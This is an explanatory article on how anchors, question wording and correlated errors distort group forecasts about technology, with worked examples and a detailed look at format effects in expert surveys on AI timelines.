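# How framing, earlier statements and authority shape group forecasts about technology and AI

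## What a group forecast is and how it can be pushed off course

A group forecast is a single prediction that combines the judgements of several people. Governments, companies and research funders commission such forecasts when no one person knows enough. The forecasts are often about technology, such as when a battery will fall to a given price or when machines will be able to do most human work. A forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level of ability is called an AI timeline.

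A group's forecast depends on more than the evidence its members bring. People may answer a question differently when its wording or format changes but its substance doesn't, which is called a framing effect. Their estimates can also be pulled towards a number they see or hear beforehand, called an anchor. The reputation and confidence of whoever spoke first can also matter.

Every group forecast has a question, a set of individual judgements and a rule for combining them, and most also involve some exchange between the members. A judgement may be a date, a quantity or a probability distribution, which spreads a person's belief over the possible answers (a 10% chance by 2035, a 50% chance by 2050, and so on). The exchange may be a meeting or just a sheet listing everyone's first answers. The usual combining rules are the mean (the average) and the median (the middle estimate), which can differ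 widely. If five people say 4, 8, 12, 16 and 100 years, the median is 12 and the mean is 28. The median can also be calculated when a member answers "never", but the mean cannot.

### Why averaging helps

The stock example of a group forecast is a contest to guess an ox's weight at a fair, which the statistician Francis Galton reported on in 1907. About 800 people competed. *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, 2019) recounts that the median guess came within 1% of the true weight. The mean was even closer. Page's *Leveraging Diversity* reports that the average squared error of the individual guesses was 2,956.0 squared pounds, while the squared error of their mean was 0.6. This means a typical guesser missed by about 54 pounds and the mean missed by less than one.

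An exact identity connects the two figures:

**squared error of the group mean = average squared individual error − variance of the estimates**

The variance is the average squared difference between the members' estimates and their mean, so it measures how much the members disagree. Page calls the identity the diversity prediction theorem. Krogh and Vedelsby derived it for groups of neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. Each person's error is the difference between their estimate and the group mean plus the difference between the group mean and the truth. When this sum is squared and averaged over the group, the cross terms vanish because differences from a mean add up to zero. The result is the variance plus the squared error of the group.

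Suppose a milestone is 10 years away and five people, answering alone, say 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 years. Their errors are −6, −2, 2, 6 and 10, so their average squared error is 36. The mean estimate is 12, and the variance around it is 32. The group is off by 2 years, and its squared error of 4 equals the average squared error minus the variance (36 − 32).

Two of the five guessed too low and three too high, so their errors partly cancelled. *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* calls it "bracketing" when estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. When two judges bracket the truth, the error of their average estimate is always smaller than the average of their individual errors, whether error is measured as distance from the truth or as that distance squared.

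People often read too much into the identity. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses that it guarantees only that the group's squared error never exceeds the average squared error of its members, not that the group beats any particular member. In the example, the people who said 8 and 12 were each off by 2 years, as was the group. The identity therefore doesn't show that someone with good reason to think herself better than the average member should defer to the group, and a LessWrong post, *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, objects to using it to argue for that kind of modesty.

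Disagreement does not by itself make a group more accurate. If the person who said 20 had said 40, the variance would have risen from 32 to 160, but the average squared error would have risen to 196, and the group would have been off by 6 years instead of 2. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) argues that variance and individual error tend to grow together, so a formula that subtracts one from the other cannot show that more diversity means less error. The identity supports only the narrower claim that, for a given level of individual error, a group does better when its members err in different directions.

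### What a shared anchor does

Now suppose all five people see the same arbitrary number, 20, before they answer, and each person's answer moves halfway towards it. They say 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. The mean is 16, the average squared individual error is 44 and the variance is 8. The group's squared error is 44 − 8 = 36, so the group now misses by 6 years. The group also appears to agree far more than before, because its answers span 8 years instead of 16.

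The members' individual accuracy has changed little. One person (the one who first said 4) has moved closer to the truth, one has not moved, and three have moved 2 to 4 years further from it. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) applies the identity before and after an influence, and finds that the change in average individual error equals the change in group error plus the change in variance. Here that is 8 = 32 − 24. The average squared error of the members rises by less than a quarter, while that of the group grows ninefold. Nearly all the damage occurs because the errors no longer cancel. Every estimate is now above the truth, so there are no low estimates to offset the high ones. Taking the median would not have helped, since it also moves from 12 to 16. A median protects against one extreme answer, but not against an influence on the whole group.

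Krogh and Vedelsby point out that the organiser of a panel can compute the members' disagreement without knowing the right answer, but cannot compute their error. They also show that the members' average squared error can never be smaller than the variance of their estimates. Before the anchor, the organiser could have worked out that these five people had an average squared error of at least 32. Afterwards, the organiser could work out only that it was at least 8, when it was actually 44. A wide spread proves that somebody is badly wrong, but a narrow spread does not show that the members are accurate. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how a biased group that has exchanged estimates can settle closely around a value far from the truth and take this for agreement.

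### Independent and correlated errors

Errors are independent when knowing one person's error doesn't help predict another's. They are correlated when people tend to miss in the same direction on the same questions. In *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, Keck and Tang (2020) explain the difference through bracketing, which means that errors fall on both sides of the right answer. Independent errors often do this, but correlated errors rarely do. The difference between the two is greater in larger groups. A very small group may land on one side by chance even when its errors are independent, while a large group gains a great deal from independence and very little without it.

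Page's slides break down the squared error one should expect from a group of *n* people:

**expected squared error = bias² + variance/*n* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × covariance**

Bias is the error that members share on average. Variance is how much one person's error scatters around that person's own bias, and covariance is how much two people's scatter moves together. Adding members shrinks only the variance term. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) reaches the same conclusion for experts of similar skill, and describes correlation as a constant penalty, however many experts there are. The arbitrary 20 in the worked example adds to the bias. A group of five hundred with the same mix of first opinions, pulled halfway to 20, would also have said 16.

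Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, expressed the loss by calculating how many independent sources would provide as much information as a given number of dependent ones. If *J* experts are equally good and every pair has errors with correlation ρ, the answer is *J* / [1 + (*J* − 1)ρ]. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 1.98. However many experts join, the number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case, and Clemen and Winkler call such upper limits "remarkably low".

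Correlations this large occur in practice. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modelled their sources and cited earlier studies that found correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. Some agreement is harmless, since two accurate forecasters will agree with each other, but agreement in error is harmful. The sources Broomell and Budescu list would produce both kinds, because experts look at the same data, have had similar training, use similar methods and discuss their views openly. A group can therefore have highly correlated errors before anyone has tried to influence it. Replacing the people with machines would not obviously help. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reviews findings that the errors of different language models are also correlated, and more so among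 the more capable ones.

### Influence with and without information

Hearing a number first can also make a group more accurate. If the original five hear a well-founded 10 instead of the arbitrary 20, and each moves halfway toward it, they say 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15. The mean is 11, and the group's squared error falls from 4 to 1. The variance is 8, the same as after the bad anchor, so nobody could tell the two groups apart by how closely their members agree.

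The two numbers differ in their origin. An influence carries information if it would probably have been different had the facts been different. A figure from a spun wheel fails this test even when the wheel happens to land on 10 and improves the forecast, because nobody had grounds to trust it beforehand. The view of an expert who has studied the matter passes, at least in part, and so does a good base rate, meaning the frequency of an outcome in a class of past cases.

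A forecast takes the outside view when it is based on how a class of similar cases turned out rather than on the details of the case at hand. A LessWrong entry, *inside outside view*, gives the example of a person who can do 20% of a project a day and so expects to finish in five days. But this person finished all earlier projects just before the deadline, and this deadline is 30 days away, so the outside view gives an estimate of 30 days. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) trace overly optimistic forecasts to the inside view, which bases predictions on plans and scenarios and neglects past statistics. The quality of an outside view depends on the class chosen. Past projects by the same person are a natural class, but for a new kind of machine, several classes may look equally natural and give quite different dates.

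Following an uninformative influence is plainly an error, but following an informative one is usually sensible for the individual, even though it can hurt the group. Suppose a real expert announces 13 years and all five people adopt that figure. Their average squared error drops from 36 to 9, so the typical member benefits from listening. But the group's squared error rises from 4 to 9, because five different errors that mostly cancelled out have been replaced by the same error from all five people. If the expert had said 11, the group would have benefited too. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) observe in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* that studies conflict on whether the group is more often helped or hurt in practice.

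*A normative theory of luck* distinguishes people who yield to others because the others may know more from people who yield because disagreeing alone is uncomfortable. The first motive is respectable, but it can still lead someone to follow a worthless number.

### Why technology forecasts are exposed

A forecaster who knows of many similar cases can check a suggested number against them. For a technology that does not yet exist, forecasters have few such cases and sometimes none, and suggestions can also influence which cases they count as similar.

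The milestones are often vague as well. "Human-level AI" might mean a system that can pass demanding examinations, do any office job, or replace workers in every occupation. One person may say 2030 and another 2060 only because they define the phrase differently. The variance then reflects differences in interpretation as much as differences in belief, and whoever chooses the wording or gives the first example partly determines the forecast.

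Long-range forecasters also wait a long time for feedback on their calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) defines a person as calibrated if, over the long run, 80% of the statements they give a probability of 0.8 turn out true. If only 70% do, the person is overconfident, and if 95% do, underconfident. Similarly, when a calibrated forecaster gives dates by which events have a 25% chance of happening, about a quarter of the events should happen by those dates. Judging calibration takes many resolved cases, since a single event that fails to happen after a forecast of 70% does not show that the forecast was bad. Weather forecasters are quite well calibrated, and Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that years of daily practice with probabilities may be the reason.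 Someone who forecasts a date 25 years off may be retired before the outcome is known. Until then, neither the forecaster nor the audience can learn from the outcome whether an anchor did any harm.

Many people who speak about a technology have a stake in what others believe about it. A company raising money benefits if people expect the technology soon, while the established firm it hopes to displace benefits if they expect it later. A campaigner may want the danger to sound close. A stake weakens the link between what a speaker says and what the facts are, though it does not make the forecast wrong, and people with stakes often have the most direct knowledge. If a founder would announce "within three years" regardless of progress in the laboratory, the announcement is no more informative than the arbitrary 20, even if the founder knows more about the matter than anyone else in the room.

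## How a number seen first pulls later estimates

The five forecasters in the worked example each moved halfway towards an arbitrary 20. Psychologists have measured how far real people move. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. Each subject said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10, and 45 in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

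The anchoring index puts the size of such an effect into one figure:

**anchoring index = (estimate after the high anchor − estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)**

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. If everyone moves the same share of the way from their own estimate to the anchor, the index equals that share. On that assumption, people moved a little over a third of the way from an estimate of about 34 to the number on the wheel.

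The anchoring index depends heavily on which anchors the experimenter picks. *Incorporating the Irrelevant* (Chapman and Johnson, 2000) describes an experiment in which people estimated the year Einstein first visited the United States. The absurd anchors 1215 and 1992 moved the answers as much as the plausible anchors 1905 and 1939. Because the index divides the shift in answers by the gap between the anchors, which was 777 years for the absurd pair and 34 for the plausible pair, it is about 23 times smaller for the absurd pair.

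*Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (Jacowitz and Kahneman, 1995) describes a way to compare anchoring across questions with different units. One group first estimates each quantity without an anchor. The experimenter uses the 15th and 85th percentiles of these estimates as the low and high anchors for everyone else, so that the anchors are about equally extreme on every question. The experimenter can then convert the anchored answers into percentiles of the first group's answers. If the anchors have no effect, the median answer after either one should fall near the 50th percentile. If it falls at the 30th after the low anchor and the 75th after the high one, the low anchor has lowered the median by 20 percentile points and the high anchor has raised it by 25. Because percentiles have no units, researchers can pool questions about river lengths with questions about running speeds.

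### Anchors in forecasts and plans

In *Anchoring and Adjustment*, Plous tested anchoring on a forecast that people cared about. Between January 1985 and May 1987, he surveyed more than 2,000 people about the chance of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Before giving an estimate, some people said whether the chance was above or below 1%, and others said whether it was above or below 90% (99% in one version). A third group saw no number. Compared with that group, people who saw the low number gave lower estimates, and people who saw the high number gave higher ones. The effect did not seem to depend on how familiar people were with nuclear issues or how much they worried about them.

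People also anchor on numbers they have produced themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The right answer is 40,320. The students apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted the result upward too little.

The same mistake can lead people to overestimate a plan's chance of success. A new product usually needs a series of steps to succeed, and the chance of success at one step is a natural starting point for judging the whole. But seven independent steps that each have a 90% chance of success have only a 48% chance of all succeeding. Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment in which most people preferred betting on a series with those odds to betting on a single event with a 50% chance. People make the opposite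 error with a system that fails if any of its many parts fails. They start from the small chance that one part breaks and underestimate the chance that the system will fail.

The wording of a forecasting question can also supply the anchor. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group about 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. For each, people named a value chosen so that the odds were 9 to 1 that the true figure lay on a particular side of it. A second group saw the median values and stated the odds that the true figure lay on that side. If the two groups had been consistent, the second group's odds would also have been 9 to 1, but the median was 3 to 1. The second group may have anchored on the value in the question, or on even odds. Surveys about AI use both formats, sometimes asking for a date and sometimes for the probability of an event by a given date.

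### Rival explanations

Tversky and Kahneman attributed the effect to insufficient adjustment. In their account, a person starts at the anchor and moves away from it until she reaches the first value that seems plausible. Since a range of values seems plausible, she stops near the end of the range closest to the anchor, so a high anchor leads to a higher estimate than a low one.

This account predicts larger effects where the range of plausible values is wide, and Chapman and Johnson cite a study that found this. Lee and Morewedge (2021) also treat the width of that range and how far people correct within it as separate parts of the effect. On this account, the first number can move someone's estimate by at most 2 months if they find anything from 2 to 4 months plausible for a routine job, but by up to 35 years if they find anything from 5 to 40 years plausible for a new technology.

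If people adjust away from an anchor in steps, those in a hurry should take fewer steps and stay closer to it. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, with four preregistered experiments and 898 people. In one, 368 people saw a low or high example answer and then estimated quantities such as the top speed of a house cat. Those with a seven-second limit took 4.2 seconds on average, compared with 9.9 for the others, but the anchors did not affect their estimates any more strongly. Time had no effect in the other three experiments either. Röseler and colleagues reject the idea that people adjust steadily in one direction, and suggest that they may move back and forth.

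That doesn't rule out adjustment altogether. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, found larger anchoring effects when people had to do another mental task at the same time, as the adjustment account predicts. Researchers also dispute whether stopping early is a mistake. Lieder and others argue that people sensibly stop adjusting when more accuracy would take too much time. Röseler and colleagues cite this work but doubt that the supporting experiments measured ordinary anchoring.

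A second theory, selective accessibility, explains the effect through memory. The comparison question leads people to test whether the anchor might be right, so they look for facts that fit it. A person who has just considered whether fusion power will arrive before 2035 may think of recent experimental successes, while one who has considered 2100 may think of decades of delay. Those facts are still easy to recall when the person makes her own estimate.

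Chapman and Johnson report a result that fits this theory. People estimated the height or the width of the Brandenburg Gate after considering an anchor for one of the two. The anchor shifted their estimates much more when it was for the dimension they were estimating, although every number was in metres. If the number had only stayed in people's minds, the dimension shouldn't have mattered so much. But other researchers have failed to replicate a key result of the theory, and Röseler and colleagues consider the theory falsified. The results of the metastudy also fit it poorly. The Brandenburg Gate result could instead mean that people use a number more when it looks like a possible answer to the question.

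According to the scale distortion theory, an anchor changes people's answers without changing their beliefs. As *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) describes it, considering a small number makes large numbers feel even larger. Someone who thinks of a bear as "very heavy" might normally estimate 400 kilograms, but after she considers 5 kilograms, 300 may already feel very heavy. This distortion should be brief, because the next number on the same scale would replace it. In *Anchoring without scale distortion*, Bahník (2021) had people compare thirteen objects with thirteen random anchors on one scale. Their estimate for each object still followed that object's anchor, even though other numbers had come in between. Scale distortion therefore can't be the whole explanation for anchoring.

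Anchoring seems to depend on how people give their answers. Röseler and colleagues found that it disappeared in the two experiments where people used a visual scale or chose between two options instead of typing a number. One of those experiments had only 60 participants, so the result needs to be replicated. If it holds up, forecasts would be prone to anchoring because people nearly always write them down as numbers.

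The last explanation is that people may take the number as a hint, reasoning that nobody would mention it without a purpose. This requires no defect of memory or effort. Chapman and Johnson note that experimenters use random numbers partly to rule out this explanation. In one study, people considered a number made from their own telephone number, which nobody could sensibly take as a clue, and then estimated when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. Chapman and Johnson also found anchoring among people who said the anchor was uninformative. Hints therefore cannot explain every anchoring effect, but they may explain a good part of the large ones.

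### Large replications and weak effects

Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions in 36 samples for *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, a project known as Many Labs. More than 5,000 people answered each question. The researchers measured the effects with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers scatter. It was 1.17 for the distance from San Francisco to New York, 1.79 for the population of Chicago, 2.23 for the height of Mount Everest and 2.42 for daily births in the United States. All four effects were far larger than most textbook effects in psychology, and all were statistically significant in every sample.

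*d* also rises when individual answers are less scattered, so a large *d* doesn't mean that people moved most of the way to the anchor. A LessWrong post, *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, points out that the difference between the means was smaller than in the original study even though *d* was larger. It also notes that Many Labs told participants whether the true answer was above or below the anchor. Taken literally, that should have worked against anchoring, because learning that Everest is higher than about 600 metres rules out only low answers and so should, if anything, raise estimates. But people rarely say "higher than 600 metres" about something ten times that height, and a participant could reasonably infer that the answer wasn't far above 600. The effects are strong, but the anchors that produced them also gave participants information about the answer.

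Schley and Weingarten's meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, pools 2,601 effect sizes. The average is 0.825, on nearly the same scale as Cohen's *d*, and it stays large after corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. If answers follow a bell curve, a typical person shown a high number first gives a higher estimate than about 80% of people shown a low one. But about 94% of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor predictor of the effect in any particular case.

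Schley and Weingarten find reduced or absent effects when the number is random, when it belongs to a different dimension, or when it merely happens to be in view. Other work agrees on all three:

- **Random numbers.** *On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (2020) reports no effect of a random anchor on what people would pay or accept for goods. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, pooled 53 studies of such valuations and found a moderate effect overall, larger for anchors that were not random.
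- **Different scales.** Chapman and Johnson describe a survey that asked Toronto residents whether they would pay $25 or $200 to clean up some lakes. Estimates of the average contribution were $14 after the low figure and $36 after the high one, an index of 0.13. Estimates of the percentage of residents who would pay $100 were 24% and 29%, which did not count as an anchoring effect.
- **Numbers in the background.** *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (2021) finds very small effects from numbers unconnected with the question. In an experiment that Chapman and Johnson describe, five pages of arithmetic with large numbers raised a later estimate of cancer incidence, but one page didn't.

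The wheel-of-fortune experiment therefore used one of the weaker kinds of anchor. A number that looks like a plausible answer pulls a forecaster's estimate more than an unrelated number does, and most numbers in a discussion of technology look like plausible answers.

### Experts and knowledge

Northcraft and Neale (1987) took estate agents to one of two houses for sale in Tucson, Arizona, and gave them twenty minutes to look around. Each agent also had a ten-page packet with the usual information, including recent sales nearby. The packets for a house were identical except for the listing price. Plous gives the agents' mean estimates for the house that professional appraisers had valued at $135,000:

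| Listing price in the packet | Agents' estimate of appraised value | Lowest offer they would accept as seller |
|---|---|---|
| $119,900 | $114,204 | $111,136 |
| $129,900 | $126,772 | $122,254 |
| $139,900 | $125,041 | $121,884 |
| $149,900 | $128,754 | $123,818 |

When the listing price rose by $30,000, from the lowest to the highest, the agents' estimate of appraised value rose by $14,550, an index of 0.49. Most of that rise came between the lowest price and the next one, and the three higher prices produced similar estimates. For this house, then, the listing price mainly affected the agents by pulling their estimates down when it was low. Only about one agent in ten named the listing price among their top three considerations. A later study, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found an index of 0.67 among agents.

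Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, found that anchors had large effects on doctors' judgements, and that making the doctors accountable for their answers did not reduce these effects. But the treatments they chose did not differ between high and low anchors. An anchored forecast may likewise leave a decision unchanged if the decision doesn't depend on the exact figure.

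The evidence is mixed on whether knowledge protects people from anchoring. *What have I just done?* tested people on their own recent behaviour, which they ought to know well, and found that anchors moved those judgements as much as judgements about other people. But *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found smaller effects among people who felt they knew more, and *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of Schley and Weingarten's analysis, also lists knowledge among the things that reduce anchoring. Knowledge may help when it narrows the range of plausible answers, which would reconcile these findings. An engineer who knows a great deal about batteries may still find a wide range of dates plausible for a battery that nobody has built.

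### Software estimates

In this literature, the task closest to technology forecasting is estimating how much work a software project will take. Software professionals do this routinely and under uncertainty. Estimates made at the very start of a project can be off by as much as a factor of four, according to research cited in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Software Estimation* (Aranda, 2005).

Aranda, who published the experiment with Steve Easterbrook the same year, gave people a description of a software project and asked how long it would take. Some people's materials included a guess of 2 months, and others' included a guess of 20. The guesser admitted to having no experience of estimation, but the guess changed people's estimates whether they used a formal model or their own judgement. Aranda also concludes that estimators tend to be too confident in their figures. An anchor evidently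 doesn't need a credible source to work, though this experiment can't show whether a credible source would have worked better.

*An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers* (2018) reports that anchors affected developers' estimates with an effect size of *d* = 1.19. The effect fell to 0.72 among developers who had attended a workshop on biases in judgement, with most of the improvement seen with the high anchor. The workshop also cut the variance of the estimates to about a third. Warnings about anchors usually achieve less, but an effect of 0.72 is still large.

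Magne Jørgensen of the Simula Research Laboratory in Norway has run many of the experiments in this field. *Software development estimation biases* (Aranda, 2012) summarises one set, in which Jørgensen and Stein Grimstad hired 374 developers from outsourcing companies and gave them information irrelevant to the work required. The information affected their estimates, and the effect was larger among developers who defined themselves strongly through their relationships with others. Such people may look harder for what a client wants to hear, which would fit the hint explanation.

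The request for an estimate can also introduce a number. In *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik compared "How much effort is required to complete X?" with "How much can be completed in Y work-hours?" Software professionals who got the second question gave much lower effort estimates for the same work. Two further studies suggested that this was a kind of anchoring.

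Most of these experiments took place in artificial conditions, where a wrong estimate had no consequences. Jørgensen and Grimstad (2011) therefore ran a field experiment, *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates*. They paid 46 outsourcing companies to estimate the same five projects and randomly gave each company either the original specification or an altered one. One altered version included a client's unrealistically low expectation of the cost. The effects were much smaller than those of similar manipulations in the laboratory. This is probably the best reason not to assume that laboratory effect sizes apply to professional forecasts. However, a company preparing an estimate has time, colleagues and records of earlier projects, while a panel forecasting an unprecedented technology may have time and colleagues but no such records.

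Aranda cites research suggesting that an estimate can influence how much effort a software project takes, because developers work to meet it. An anchored software estimate may therefore come true, whereas guessing how many African countries belong to the United Nations doesn't change the number.

### How far a reasoner should move

A forecaster who hears an informative number should still move towards it, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, gives the distance. If her uncertainty and the source's error both follow bell curves, and the two errors are independent, then:

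**new estimate = own estimate + *w* × (number heard − own estimate)**

**where *w* = own variance / (own variance + source's variance)**

Suppose a forecaster expects a technology to arrive in 20 years, with a standard deviation of 10 years. A specialist says 8 years, and the errors in such specialists' forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 years. The variances are 100 and 400, so *w*, the weight she should give the specialist's forecast, is 100/500, or 0.2. She should move a fifth of the 12-year distance, to 17.6 years. If the specialist's error were as small as her own, she should move halfway, to 14 years. If the 8 came from spinning a wheel, she should stay at 20 years because the number would tell her nothing about the technology.

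For someone who follows this rule, the anchoring index equals *w*, so a positive index can be correct. An index above *w* gives the source too much weight, and one below *w* gives it too little. An index of 0.36 is far too high for a number from a wheel, since it would be right for a source whose typical error was about 1.3 times one's own. The estate agents' index of 0.49 amounts to treating the listing price as roughly as reliable as their own valuation. That might be quite reasonable in an ordinary market, since sellers usually set prices with some knowledge of the house, and the agents had no way of knowing that the experimenters had altered this price. The agents can be faulted, though, because so few of them mentioned the price as an important consideration.

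The right value of *w* changes if the specialist relies on the same evidence as the forecaster, because their errors are then correlated. With the standard deviations of 10 and 20 years from the example, a correlation of 0.5 brings *w* down to exactly zero, so the forecaster should keep her estimate even though the specialist knows something about the question.

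## How question wording changes forecasts of AI

A forecaster cannot ignore the question the way she can ignore a number she doubts. Whoever writes the question decides whether she answers with a date or a probability, and often what she thinks about just beforehand. Much of the evidence on how this affects forecasts of AI comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts has run four times since 2016 among people who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents.

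### Asking for a date or a probability

ESPAI's questions about timing come in two formats. In the fixed-years format, respondents give the probability that a milestone will be feasible within 10 years, within 20, and within 40 or 50. In the fixed-probabilities format, they give the number of years until that probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. Each respondent gets one format, chosen at random, for the whole survey. The two halves should therefore hold much the same beliefs, so a large difference between their answers has to come from the format.

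Either way, each person supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fit a curve to these points that gives the probability of the milestone by any future year. They use the gamma distribution, whose curve starts at 0% today and climbs towards 100%, and adjust two numbers, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches over time, to bring it as close as possible to the three points. They then average all the respondents' probabilities for each future year. The headline forecast is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

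The best-known milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition excludes tasks for which being human is an advantage, such as jury service, and respondents are told to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. In 2023, the date by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving was 34 years away in answers to fixed-years questions and 17 years away in answers to fixed-probabilities questions. Grace and colleagues weighted the two formats equally and got 2047, 24 years away.

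The curves did not create this difference. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the answers to the HLMI questions as people typed them:

| Fixed-years question | Median answer | Fixed-probabilities question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | Years until a 10% chance | 5 |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | Years until a 50% chance | 20 |
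| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Years until a 90% chance | 50 |

The typical respondent who was asked for the year when HLMI would reach a 50% chance (the fixed-probabilities question) named a date 20 years away. The typical respondent who was asked for the chance of HLMI within a set number of years (the fixed-years question) gave 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. Forecasts for single occupations show the same pattern. About 85% of fixed-probabilities respondents put the date for a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople in 2043 or earlier, while half of fixed-years respondents gave a chance of 50% or less by 2043.

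Answers vary far more between individual respondents than between question formats. The middle 70% of respondents put the probability of HLMI within 20 years anywhere from 4% to 75%. Averaging over 1,714 people removes most of this variation, but it doesn't remove a shift that the format causes in everyone's answers.

AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports that AI experts gave later forecasts under the fixed-years format in the first survey, in 2016, and during preparations for it. Workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, did the same, so the effect is not limited to AI researchers. Grace and colleagues report it again in the 2022 survey. A different team ran a follow-up in 2019, but AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that this team reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI, so much of its data is not directly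 comparable with the other surveys. With framing effects this large, a change of wording between two surveys can look like a change of opinion. However, a change of format cannot explain why the forecast date for HLMI moved closer between 2022 and 2023, because even the later of the two 2023 figures (34 years) is below the combined figure for 2022 (37 years).

It is unclear why the two formats produce different answers. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment on odds, the people who judged a given value may have started from even odds. If ESPAI respondents did this, fixed-years answers should be closer to 50% than the other group's answers imply. They are at 40 years but not at 10 years, where the fixed-years median is only 10%. The fixed-probabilities group had already reached 10% at 5 years. The fixed-years answers are lower at every horizon, which looks more like scepticism than a pull towards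 50%.

The two formats affect sceptics differently. Someone who doubts that HLMI will ever arrive can answer 0% for all three years in the fixed-years format. In the other format, she has to name the year in which its chance reaches 90%, and the wording suggests that there is one. The mean answer to that question was about 457,000 years, so some people evidently typed enormous numbers. Others may have settled for 100 years. The years in the fixed-years questions could also be hints, if respondents assume that someone chose 10, 20 and 40 for a reason.

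AI Impacts does not know which format produces more reliable answers, so averaging the answers from the two is reasonable. But averaging helps most if the true date lies between them, which would not be the case if HLMI turned out to be 10 or 60 years away.

### What the analysis adds

Answers in different formats cannot be averaged directly, so analysts have to choose a type of curve to fit to the answers and a rule for combining the curves. Adamczewski reran the 2023 analysis with other choices to see which ones changed the results.

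The aggregate forecast barely changed when Adamczewski replaced gamma curves with curves that pass exactly through all three points in each respondent's forecast. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it generally cannot pass through three points, and the fitting method used in earlier analyses tends to match two of them well and fit the third poorly. For example, one respondent put the chance of a milestone at 90% within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski informally estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. He says he doesn't fully understand why the aggregate forecast changed so little, but it may be because most of the fits were acceptable.

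The rule for combining the curves matters much more. Suppose five people give a milestone a 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 92% chance by 2060. The mean is 32% and the median is 5%. For 2200, they say 20%, 50%, 80%, 100% and 100%, so the mean is 70% and the median is 80%. A minority of high estimates raises the mean in the early years, and a minority of low estimates lowers it in the later years. Adamczewski found this pattern for every milestone he examined. The median forecast is therefore more concentrated than the mean, and it can give a quite different date for a given probability.

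He chose the median but had very little confidence that it was an improvement, and the alternatives have worse problems. Averaging years instead of probabilities fails because a few enormous answers push every average towards infinity. The geometric mean of odds gives more weight to very small and very large probabilities. It fails because many respondents answer exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can decide the group's result.

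Writers who cite ESPAI also choose which of its results to report. The survey has a second milestone, full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, the date for a 50% chance of FAOL was 2116, 69 years after the date for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported at least one of these dates. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. This small sample suggests that most readers have seen only the earlier date.

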